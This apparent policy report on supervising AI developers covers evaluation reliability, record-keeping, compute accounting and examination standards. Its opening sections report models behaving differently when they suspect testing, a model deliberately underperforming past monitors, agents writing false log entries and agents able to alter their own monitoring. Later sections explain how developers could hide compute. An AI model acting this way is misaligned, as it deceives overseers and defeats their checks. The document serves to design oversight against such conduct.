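The examiners' reruns can make a model look much safer than it is if the model knows it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that measured this effect in OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed the parts of the model's reasoning that speculated about being in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

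Models do not always write down that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness of testing in the internal states of its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. An examiner who read only the reasoning traces would have missed most of it. OpenAI found that its Astra model, when prompted, could deliberately underperform in ways that escaped monitors built to catch this.

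Apollo proposes giving outside evaluators access to internal states and to any tools the developer uses to reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested. When Anthropic used such tools on two models, it saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour, so the tools can reveal problems that ordinary tests miss. Apollo has an interest in wider access, but these results support its case. The remedy is incomplete because the altered model is not quite the one the developer uses, and nobody knows how much unspoken awareness of testing current methods miss.

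Examiners should therefore avoid resting a conclusion on tests alone. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about *subversion*, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the means of aligning or controlling it or its successors:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
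- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect reasoning that led to it.

Only the second depends on how the model behaves in a test designed to find subversion. Examiners can check the first against training tasks and the third against records of real work, which gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Apollo's current pilot at OpenAI examines all four areas.

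### Staff who hold back

Employees also behave differently when they know someone is watching. Charnock and colleagues attribute employees' self-censorship to psychological pressure, company culture and legal worries.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why staff might be cautious. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that three former employees accused OpenAI of punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. They said the dismissals might have a "chilling" effect on employees, according to *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open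 letter* (Dent, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell which side is right, but the dismissals may affect colleagues either way, because anyone unsure where the company draws the line between helping an outside investigator and mishandling information has a reason to say less.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners, calls for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. Private conversations would help, but they don't protect an employee whose manager later works out who talked. The letter's condition on retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who speak to them.

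A supervision statute could close that gap by making it illegal to punish anyone for answering an examiner's questions and by exempting those answers from confidentiality agreements with the company. Examiners could also make individual employees harder to identify. At Alder, they interviewed the whole test team so that being interviewed did not reveal who had complained. They then searched the logs and messages for evidence that could replace the tester's word. Some employees would still stay silent, so examiners should never treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a safeguard works.

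## Which records and compute logs must a developer keep?

At Alder, an invented developer, examiners could challenge a safety claim because the company had kept its test logs, an earlier checkpoint and its staff's messages. Examiners can repeat a test on a model that still exists, but they can't observe a job an agent finished in May or the meeting where the model was approved for internal use. If nobody recorded those events, examiners must rely on what staff remember and are willing to say. No law in force is known to require a developer to keep all the records examiners would need, particularly a log of how it used its chips.

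A developer's records can have gaps, like those METR found in OpenAI's transcripts, without any intent to deceive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some AI companies offer customers "zero data retention", which means the company stores neither those customers' prompts nor the model's answers.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) compares record-keeping with stationing auditors inside a company and finds that record-keeping is easier to introduce but provides weaker evidence. Scher is considering an international ban on some kinds of AI research, but the comparison also holds for a domestic supervisor. Resident examiners would still need the records to decide where to look, and they could check them against what they saw.

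### The records worth keeping

Examiners could review most of a developer's work if the developer kept eight kinds of record. The retention periods suggested in the table are based on the five-year and ten-year periods in existing AI rules, but are shorter for records that take up a lot of storage or intrude heavily on privacy.

| Record | Question it answers | How long to keep it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
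| Training-run register | What did the company train, starting from which model and with how much compute? | Ten years | Reveals research strategy |
| Evaluation results with settings | Was the test fair, and could someone repeat it? | Ten years after release | Some tests contain dangerous material |
| Checkpoints | When did an ability appear, and did later training hide it? | Final version: five years after use ends. Earlier versions: a spaced sample for two years | Theft |
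| Decisions to deploy internally | Who approved the use, on what evidence and over whose objections? | Five years after use ends | Staff may write less candidly |
| Agent transcripts | What did the agents do, and what reasoning did they write down? | Everything for six months; a sample and anything linked to an alert for five years | Large volume; personal data and trade secrets |
| Incidents | What went wrong, when did staff notice and did the repair work? | Five years | Details could help attackers |
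| Changes to safeguards | Which monitors and permissions were active on a given day? | Five years | Amounts to a map of the company's defences |
| Compute log | Which chips ran which job, for how long and on whose authority? | Job records: five years. Raw power and usage readings: one year | Reveals research strategy |

The training-run register should include failed and abandoned runs, since a company might abandon a run because the model behaved badly. The log of safeguard changes is the easiest record to overlook. If a team switches off a monitor for a weekend to fix a fault, every document describing the monitor remains accurate, and only the change log shows that the agents were unmonitored during that time.

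Records of internal deployment need to contain more than a signature. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) lists questions that a developer should be able to answer, including how long models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A developer can answer the second question only if it has logged each change and each review. The paper notes that California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice require some reporting on internal use, but neither specifies what information to give.

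Storing checkpoints is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Baker and colleagues put the price of a two-terabyte drive at $90 in 2024, so the drives for 100 checkpoints would cost about $9,000. Backups, security and the extra data needed to resume training would multiply that several times, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the cost of the training run. Theft is a bigger concern, because every stored checkpoint is another copy that someone could steal. For that reason, the suggestion in the table is to keep only a sample of the earlier ones.

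Transcripts take up more space. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing a large model's inputs and outputs for a month adds on the order of 0.01% to the cost of running it. On the same assumptions, keeping everything for five years would add roughly 1%, which is affordable but no longer negligible. Six months is a reasonable compromise because a company may take months to understand an incident, as OpenAI did in 2026. A company in that position that deleted transcripts after 30 days would lose the evidence before it knew what to look for.

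Privacy is a stronger reason to keep fewer records. Baker and colleagues suggest short retention periods, encrypted storage in the data owner's own country, and letting large customers keep their own logs and produce them on request. They also suggest that the inspector, without seeing the contents, choose a random sample to preserve, so that the company cannot pick the flattering ones. Examiners looking at internal deployment have little need for the public's conversations with a chatbot, so a supervisor could avoid much of the privacy problem by requiring the developer to keep transcripts only for its own agents. Those transcripts will still contain some personal data, mostly about staff.

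### Records that nobody can quietly change

US financial regulation has long had to guard against companies altering their own records. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep core records such as ledgers for six years and business communications for three. They can store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase. Since a 2022 rule change, they can instead use a system that logs every alteration and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, so that an examiner can recreate the original.

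The second option suits AI development better, because engineers constantly revise test code and configuration files. But no storage system captures what staff discuss on private apps. Between 2021 and 2024 the SEC fined dozens of financial firms whose employees had discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps, leaving the firms without records they were required to keep. An AI developer's staff could just as easily discuss a worrying test result that way.

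Nuclear regulation is more helpful on what a record should contain. Appendix B of 10 CFR Part 50, the quality-assurance rules for US nuclear plants, requires operators to keep enough records to document all work affecting quality. A test record must identify who recorded the data, the type of observation, the result, whether the result was acceptable and what the operator did about any deficiency. An equivalent record for an AI evaluation would name the tester and the exact model version, and give the tools, time limit, number of attempts and number of refusals. It would also state who judged the result acceptable and what the developer did next. With such a record, Alder's examiners would have seen at once how many of the failures were refusals.

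A developer can also make tampering detectable without showing anyone the records. Each evening it sends the supervisor a *hash* of that day's records, a short string of characters that doesn't reveal the contents but changes completely if anyone alters them. Each hash also covers the previous day's hash, so if someone later removes a day, the hashes that follow no longer match. If examiners ask for the records a year later, they recompute the hashes and compare them with those the supervisor received. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes doing this for all traffic in and out of a data centre, then requiring the operator to show that its declared jobs account for the traffic.

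A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the developer sent the hash, but not that the record was true or complete. This matters more for AI than for banking because agents can write false entries, as some of OpenAI's did. Developers should therefore record agents' actions with a separate system that the agents have no permission to change.

### What the law requires now

Existing AI laws require much less than the eight records above.

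| Rule | What the developer must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Current technical documentation, including the training process, training compute and evaluation results | Ten years after release for the copy that a non-EU provider's representative holds |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Model documentation and descriptions of evaluations and safeguards; data on serious incidents | Ten years after release; five years for incident data |
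| California SB 53 | The unredacted version of anything the developer removed from its published documents | Five years |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Appears to follow California | Five years |

The European rules cover the most, but they mainly call for descriptions. A description of Alder's test would probably have included the score but not the logs needed to explain it. The EU's AI Office could request those logs, but it couldn't get them if the provider had already deleted them.

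The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have set a stronger rule. It required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Later amendments replaced much of the text with language modelled on California's, and appear to have removed this duty. A supervision statute should restore it, because an examiner who cannot repeat a test has to take the developer's word for the result.

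### From chip snapshots to compute accounting

Examiners can check the compute log against physical evidence. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so a developer cannot hide one just by deleting a file.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early design. At random moments, software built into each chip would save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory and record a hash of that copy. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the transcripts of the training runs that produced the hashed weights. Governments would also track chip sales, so that a developer could not train on chips unknown to inspectors.

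Random checks need few inspections. For a company with 100,000 chips and a limit of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP per training run, Shavit calculated that inspecting around 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run that used twice the limit within 30 days of its end. But the method depends on tamper-resistant logging inside the chips, and many chips already in use lacked the necessary security features.

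Later proposals therefore pay more attention to how the chips' time was used. In *compute accounting*, as Baker and colleagues describe it, an inspector compares the chip-hours a company had with the chip-hours its declared work would have used. If few are left over, the company cannot have used them for a large secret run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also proposes that the data-centre operator keep a register of jobs, and that parts of declared jobs be re-run to confirm that they happened.

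Research in 2026 has concentrated on checking the logs with instruments that the operator does not control. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) explains that an operator who can falsify a chip's own readings and will accept some loss of performance can defeat any software that relies on them. The paper therefore uses the inspector's own current sensor.

A simpler instrument is a power meter for the whole site. Training alternates about once a second between bursts of calculation and pauses in which the chips exchange results, and this rhythm shows in the site's power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise tested hid training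 in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model. These results are promising, but the power data came from a simulation, and other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method on one real chip. The method compares the chip's current with recordings of permitted work and flags anything unfamiliar. It detected hidden training well, but an operator who secretly trained a model while the inspector was making the recordings could prevent the method from detecting that training, without causing any alarms.

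Much of this research assumes that the inspector cannot trust the operator at all, as with a rival state. A domestic supervisor can demand invoices, interview staff and seek penalties for false records, so it could start with the developer's own logs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that frontier companies already track their compute meticulously because it costs so much. The supervisor could add a cheap site meter, and leave sensors on individual chips until examiners had a reason to distrust the logs.

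### Reconciling one quarter

Suppose Alder has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the figure for Nvidia's H100. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed, their *utilisation*. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the standard formula:

> FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

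Alder's chips together perform 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would occupy all of them for 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days, so quarterly checks would give examiners at least one chance to notice it.

In a 90-day quarter, 20,000 chips supply 43.2 million chip-hours. Alder's logs account for 40 million. At 40% utilisation, Alder could have performed about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP of unexplained computation in the remaining 3.2 million chip-hours, as much as 1,480 chips would perform if they ran all quarter.

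Whether that is a lot depends on what the examiners are worried about. It is under 5% of the California threshold, and at this rate Alder would need more than five years to reach the threshold in secret. But it is nearly 15 times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and would be enough for extensive further training of a model Alder already has. The figure depends on the assumed utilisation, which Baker and colleagues say can range from below 1% to around 90%. At 90%, Alder could have performed 10^25 FLOP in the missing hours.

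The examiners begin by checking the number of chips, since every other figure depends on it. They compare purchase invoices, delivery records and leases with Alder's inventory. If the invoices showed 21,000 chips, the gap would grow by 2.16 million hours. They then check a random sample of serial numbers on site and make sure the machines work. Checking labels alone is not enough, as Avellar and Grunewald describe. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had put copied serial-number stickers on dummy servers to hide that the real ones had gone to China.

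Next, the examiners match the jobs in the compute log to the training-run register, the evaluation records and the cloud bills. The bills are especially useful because they come from another company, which has a financial incentive to charge for every hour. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend comparing a cloud provider's allocation logs with its billed hours.

Power records can then show whether the missing chips were working or idle, but examiners need readings for individual racks of servers, because the site's total consumption is too crude to explain a 7% gap. In their simulation, Kimpson and colleagues assume that one chip's equipment draws a constant 250 watts plus up to 850 more when busy. If all the logged jobs ran at full power, Alder's site would use 44.8 gigawatt-hours in the quarter with the missing chips idle and 47.5 with them busy. A meter can easily measure that difference,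 but the two cases would look the same if the logged jobs drew just 70 watts less per chip than the examiners assumed.

With those readings and the repair records, they might reach this result:

| | Million chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Total available | 43.2 | Invoices, leases, inventory and site checks |
| Logged jobs | 40.0 | Register, evaluation records and cloud bills |
| Repairs and outages | 1.1 | Repair tickets and orders for parts |
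| Idle | 1.5 | Power readings for individual racks |
| **Unexplained** | **0.6** | None |

The developer could still have hidden about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP in the unexplained hours. Some are normal, because engineers run quick tests and forget to label them. The examiners should ask which chips the hours came from and when. Hours scattered across thousands of chips suggest poor record-keeping, but the developer should explain why 600 neighbouring chips are missing from the log for the same six weeks.

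### How a developer could defeat the count

Unreported sites are the most serious gap, because a developer could keep a perfect log of 20,000 chips and run another 20,000 elsewhere. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge for verification. A licensed company would find them harder to hide than a state would. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) puts the power needs of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts, enough for around 80,000 households. Examiners can look in the company's accounts for the electricity contracts and construction bills from a site that size. Its builders, maintenance crews and finance staff would also know about it, and Baker and colleagues list all of them as potential whistleblowers. Examiners could more easily miss chips rented through a subsidiary or a business partner.

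A single training run can also be spread over many sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that it is technically feasible to spread a run across data centres near 23 gas power plants, linked by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. A developer should therefore keep a single log covering every chip it controls or rents, because separate logs for each site could make one enormous run look like 23 ordinary ones.

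*Mislabelled jobs* don't change the total compute logged, but they misstate how it was used. For example, a developer might log a training run as serving customers. Examiners can pick jobs at random and have the developer re-run a short stretch of each from a saved checkpoint. The result should be very close to the next saved checkpoint. This is another reason to keep some earlier checkpoints.

Compute labels can mislead even when developers apply them honestly. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, and much of the compute goes to producing the attempts, which looks like ordinary use of the model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* identifies sorting compute by use as the main practical difficulty. It separates several stages of training from evaluation, experiments, internal use and service to customers. The supervisor should define such categories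 itself, because if each company chose its own, a shift of compute from customers to internal research agents might not show up in the figures.

A developer could evade a compute threshold by training a model in several stages, each below the threshold and each with a different cloud provider, or by using several providers at once. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare these *split runs* to breaking up a bank deposit to avoid a reporting rule. They note that cloud providers already record the hardware each customer uses, the duration, the network traffic and the energy, but not the customer's code or data. They judge that detection is probably feasible if the few providers able to host frontier training verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to one another or to a regulator. *Detecting Hidden ML Training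 With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that this works only if each provider correctly recognises which jobs are training.

The training-run register offers a simpler way to track runs split into stages. Each entry would include a hash of the weights the run started from and another of the weights it produced. If three runs used 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, and the second and third each started from the weights the previous run produced, the hashes would link them into one model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. California's law already counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold, and the register would supply the evidence for that total. A licensed developer would gain little from splitting a run, because the licence covers the whole company. Splitting would mainly help an unlicensed developer trying to stay below the threshold. Examiners would not normally see that developer's records,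 so the supervisor would need reports from cloud providers to find it.

Even an accurate count misses small experiments. Scher cites research which found that developers had produced around half of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10^21 FLOP. Alder's 0.6 million unexplained hours could contain more than 800 experiments of that size. Examiners would have to rely on code changes, meeting notes and conversations with the researchers to learn about research on this scale.

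## Should examiners check rules or judge risk?

An examiner can learn from good records what a developer did, but needs a standard to decide whether it was good enough. Regulators use two kinds. In a *compliance-checking examination*, examiners test whether a company followed specified rules or commitments. In a *risk-focused examination*, they concentrate on where harm is most likely or would be largest, and judge whether the company manages those risks well. US bank and nuclear regulators moved towards judging risk between 1995 and 2000. In 2025 and 2026, the bank regulators restricted that judgement after complaints that examiners were criticising paperwork and inventing rules.

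### One developer, two findings

Birch, another invented developer, wrote its safety framework when people used its model mainly as a chatbot. The framework lists twelve tests of how the model answers questions, for example about weapons or malicious software. Birch ran all twelve on its latest model, and the results stayed below its danger thresholds. But 70% of the model's computing time now goes to agents that write and run code inside Birch, often overnight, and none of the tests involves an agent.

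A compliance-checking examiner might write:

> Birch's framework requires twelve tests before release. Birch completed all twelve on time and kept the results. The examiners repeated two of the tests, obtained similar scores and found no breach.

A risk-focused examiner might write:

> Agents inside Birch account for 70% of the model's use, but Birch has not tested how they behave. Some of them can change the software that monitors them. Birch must remove that access now and test the agents under working conditions within 30 days.

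Both findings are accurate. A competent auditor with a checklist could reach the finding that clears Birch, but the other requires someone who knows why an agent's access to monitoring software matters.

Conversely, if Birch had skipped one test, for a danger that its model was far too weak to pose, the compliance-checking examiner would report a breach, while the risk-focused examiner might only mention it in conversation. But a skipped test can be a sign that a company takes its commitments lightly.

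### How bank and nuclear regulators changed

Until the 1990s, US bank examiners spent much of their time testing transactions. They read loan files, judged whether each loan was sound and lawful, and assessed the bank's condition on a particular date. By the mid-1990s, large banks were trading derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else such as an interest rate, and could change their exposure within a day. In 1995 the OCC introduced "supervision by risk", under which examiners assessed each bank against nine categories of risk. In 1996 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to identify a bank's main risks before a visit, concentrate on those, and test fewer transactions where the bank's own controls were sound.

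As a side effect of this change, examiners had to look at a bank's policies, committees and reporting lines to judge whether it could control its future risks. This later gave banks grounds to complain that examiners were criticizing their processes.

In the 1990s the NRC scored nuclear plants in broad areas such as operations and maintenance, and operators complained that the scores were subjective. In April 2000, after a trial the year before, it introduced the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP) at all operating plants. Inspectors now choose what to inspect partly by how much a fault there would raise the estimated chance of an accident, and the NRC uses similar estimates to decide how seriously to treat what they find. It calls this approach *risk-informed* rather than risk-based because the rules still apply. An operator must correct even a minor breach, but the NRC usually leaves the correction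 to the operator's own programme.

### The dispute over process

The think tank American Action Forum argues that bank examiners have extended their discretion to areas that have little to do with a bank's health, and that their findings "often operate as de facto mandates". The more serious charge is that examiners make rules through supervision. A US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it can bind anyone. If examiners privately tell each of ten banks to set up the same kind of risk committee, the effect is much the same as a rule, but the public has had no chance to object.

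The Federal Reserve responded with internal guidance, which it published on 18 November. In the memo, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Aiken and Williams (2025) told examiners to put material financial risks first and not let processes, procedures and documentation that pose no such risk distract them. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, sharply rebuked the policy (Hill, 2025, *Fed Pushes To Shift Oversight Focus In Examiner Guidance*) and cautioned against narrowing oversight (Orrick, 2025, *Fed issues new supervisory principles*). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in its announcement that the aim was to sharpen supervision, not narrow it (Federal Reserve, 2025).

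An April 2026 revision, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), requires a "significant probability of significant harm" to a bank's finances before staff issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) on safety grounds, unless significant harm has already happened. An enforcement action for an unsafe practice needs an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", where abnormal means substantially higher than significant. In *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), two partners at the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine call this an "abnormal-squared" standard and welcome it.

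The April text also changed the response to a weakness that a bank finds itself: if the bank promptly starts a reasonable correction, examiners will normally make only a non-binding observation. Another change requires examiners to close a finding as soon as the bank has corrected the problem, without waiting to see whether the correction lasts, and to issue a new finding if it fails. An AI supervisor should copy the first change because it gives companies a reason to look for their own faults. The second would be risky for AI, because an agent could do serious damage before anyone noticed that a safeguard had lapsed. On 24 September, a third version, the Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), added guidance on further issues.

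The OCC and the FDIC chose a binding regulation instead. They proposed it in October 2025, received 36 comments and published the final text on 1 September 2026. The OCC (2026) and the FDIC kept the proposed thresholds for MRAs and enforcement actions, but they made several changes:

- They dropped bank employees and other individuals from the definition of an unsafe practice. One person's misconduct rarely endangers a large bank, so someone could have escaped punishment there and repeated the misconduct at a smaller one.
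- They required examiners to base findings on objective facts and sound reasoning.
- They explained that a breach of law would lead to an MRA only if it was substantive, for instance if it was repeated or involved self-dealing by insiders.

The final rule also addresses much of the criticism that examiners make rules through supervision. Examiners may not turn an observation into an MRA just because the bank has ignored it for years, and a bank does not have to adopt what examiners consider best practice.

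Opponents told the agencies that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble, and that waiting until harm was likely would often mean acting too late. The agencies replied that nobody had demonstrated the link and that it did not match their experience. In its own analysis, the OCC expects the rule to save banks more than $100 million a year, but acknowledges that a narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure. It considers this unlikely. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, says the rule gives banks more of the responsibility for managing downside risk.

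Examiners still have broad discretion under the rule. The agencies refused to list the generally accepted standards of prudent operation, define "material" with a number or set a minimum probability of harm, because they thought numbers would give a false sense of precision. They also argued that the MRA standard would have let examiners act on Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to rising interest rates in 2022.

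Both sides therefore want examiners to judge risk. They disagree about how early examiners may step in as a careless process develops into a loss. For AI, the critics of the reforms have the better argument, because examiners who missed a weak process could not detect the problem from capital and earnings, as bank examiners can.

### Checking developers against their own frameworks

An examiner who checks AI developers' compliance with rules could start with their safety frameworks. California's SB 53 already holds large developers to the frameworks they publish. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that outside checks remain limited, partly because no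 standardised external audits exist. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may begin to change that.

Such checks would probably find some broken promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking, which help people identify AI-generated content, and worst on securing model weights.

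*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how a private reviewer could check a framework. It distinguishes a *compliance review*, which assesses whether a company follows its framework, from an *adequacy review*, which assesses whether the framework and how the company applies it are good enough. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews when the paper appeared.

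The main difficulty is that many commitments are too general to test. The paper's solution is to translate each one into *controls*, specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. Suppose a developer promises that its *safety case*, the documented argument that a model is safe enough to use, will stay accurate after release. The company could support that promise with five controls:

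- It names two people to monitor the safety case.
- It has a procedure for passing incidents up to the engineer on call.
- It sorts reports from users and sends them to product managers.
- It reviews the possible threats every quarter.
- It holds a meeting about the safety case after each release.

The reviewer can test a random selection of controls, or can grade the maturity of a process on a five-point scale, from improvised to excellent, and compare the grade with a target. Grading suits complicated processes better, but it costs more to set up and leaves more room for disagreement.

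The most thorough version of Homewood and colleagues' proposal is a yearly review by a large accounting firm working with specialists in the field. The developer would delay certain releases or other steps until it complied in key areas. They cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. A supervisor could get these benefits cheaply, and developers would know in advance what examiners would check.

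But this method rewards weak promises. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before some decisions, a commitment it could never break. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, described its risk thresholds as "speculative". Suppose another invented developer, Cedar, has a framework that promises only "appropriate testing". If Birch runs eleven of its twelve tests and Cedar runs only three, a compliance review finds a breach at Birch and none at Cedar. Legal penalties would give developers more reason to promise less.

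Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional wording with *if-then commitments*, which state what the company will do when a specified condition arises. A legislature could go further and set minimum contents for every framework. In the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues list the required level of detail among the choices California still has to make.

Even precise promises can become outdated, as Birch's did, and an adequacy review could catch that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* attempts a similar review from outside by scoring published frameworks against a set of criteria. But a reader of Birch's framework would not know how Birch used its model, so only someone with inside access could see that the tests no longer matched the use.

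### A standard for judging risk

Examiners who judge risk can pursue a danger that nobody foresaw when the rules were written, but a developer needs a way to challenge them if they are wrong. The standard they use therefore has to be clear enough for an appeal panel to apply.

Banking's enforcement standard would be a bad choice for an AI statute. Commenters warned the OCC and the FDIC that requiring harm to be "likely" could stop them from acting on low-probability risks with a very large impact. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that Birch's agents do $20 billion of damage to other companies, and a 60% chance that a billing fault costs its customers $5 million. The expected loss is $400 million from the agents and $3 million from the billing fault, but only the billing fault is likely to do harm. An AI statute should require a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is larger.

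Nobody could defend the 2% figure in practice. The Federal Reserve's April standard requires staff to have enough evidence that their estimates of probability and severity are plausible. That would lead to constant disputes in a field with no accepted measures of either. The OCC and FDIC require facts and sound reasoning, which is a better model.

The two agencies also declined to say who bears the burden of proof. For AI, this could decide many cases, because often neither side will be able to show how dangerous a practice is. One fair division would require examiners to first describe a specific way serious harm could occur, supported by facts about that developer. The developer would then have to show that it had the risk under control. At Birch, a general fear of agents would not be enough, but examiners could point to the agents' access to monitoring software, and Birch would then have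 to produce a test or a safeguard in reply.

An appeal panel should include technical experts from outside the examination team. It should check whether the evidence supports the finding rather than repeat the whole examination, which would take months. If the possible harm is severe, the supervisor should be able to keep a temporary restriction in place during the appeal.

### A mixed design

A supervisor could combine the two approaches by enforcing a short list of hard rules and leaving everything else to risk-focused examination, with written reasons for every finding. The list might contain five rules:

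1. Give examiners truthful answers and the access that the licence requires.
2. Keep the required records.
3. Report serious incidents by the deadline.
4. Complete every test in the safety framework before using or releasing a new model.
5. Update the framework before any new use exceeds 10% of a model's computing time.

The table applies this design to five invented cases.

| Case | Result under the hard rules | Result of risk-focused work |
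|---|---|---|
| Birch tests a chatbot but mostly runs agents | Breach of rule 5 | Finding: restrict the agents' access and test them |
| A developer reports a serious incident three days late | Breach of rule 3 | Nothing more, unless lateness is a habit |
| Cedar promises only "appropriate testing" and runs three tests | No breach | Finding, if three tests leave a serious risk unexamined |
| An examiner prefers a competitor's monitoring software | No breach | Observation only, unless the current software misses serious misbehaviour |
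| A new training method might teach models to hide their reasoning, and no accepted test exists | No breach | Request for evidence, then perhaps a finding |

The design handles the first four cases well. Under Rule 5, examiners can find Birch's gap without expert judgement, because they can calculate the 10% from the compute log. A developer could evade the rule by dividing its agents' work into several small categories, but a risk-focused examiner would still see what the agents were doing. Cedar gains nothing from its vague promise, and the examiner with a favourite product cannot require that product.

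Written reasons make this discretion easier to control. Each finding should give the facts, explain how they could lead to harm, and describe an adequate correction. The Federal Reserve's April text has a useful test for the wording: a typical bank employee should be able to understand both the weakness and what its absence would look like. But reasons take time to write, and examiners may come to prefer citing breaches of hard rules because those are easier to defend. The supervisor could watch for this by tracking how many of its findings rest on judgement.

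The supervisor can also use its findings to improve the rules. If examiners tell three developers to stop agents from changing the software that monitors them, the supervisor should publicly propose that requirement as a rule and invite comments. Developers could then challenge it, and examiners could check compliance quickly once it was adopted.

The new training method is the hardest case. The examiners may have good reasons to worry but no way to test whether they are right, and the developer may be unable to prove that the method is safe. If the examiners can't explain how harm might occur, they should ask for more evidence and let the work continue. If they can, they could limit the method to small models until the developer has a credible way to detect hidden reasoning. The limit could delay a harmless improvement by months, and an appeal panel would have little more evidence than the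 examiners had.

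## How can safety practices be compared across companies?

An examiner who knows only one developer can tell whether its safeguards have improved since last year, but not whether its weakest safeguard is typical of the industry. Bank supervisors find this out through a *horizontal review*, which examines the same practice at several companies at about the same time, using the same questions. No government appears to have run one on AI developers. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, came closest in early 2026, when four companies took part in a single assessment. Other groups compare developers from outside, using model tests or published policies.

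### How the Federal Reserve runs a horizontal review

The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle*, a guide to how it supervises the largest US banks, calls horizontal examinations a "hallmark" of the programme. A review has six steps, the last of them optional:

1. Senior staff choose one practice. They approve the year's plans for all the banks together, so they can pick a subject that matters at several of them. A scope memo then lists the objectives and the questions that examiners must answer.
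2. Each bank receives a letter with the scope and the documents the examiners want. The requests are largely the same, but examiners may adjust them where a bank's business differs.
3. Examiners work at the banks in parallel. Either one team covers every bank, or each bank's usual team follows a shared scope. A single team should judge more consistently, while the usual teams know their banks better.
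4. A panel calibrates the judgements. The examiners write up their conclusions, including any disagreements among themselves, and experienced supervisors from across the programme question the proposed findings. They often compare similar problems at different banks.
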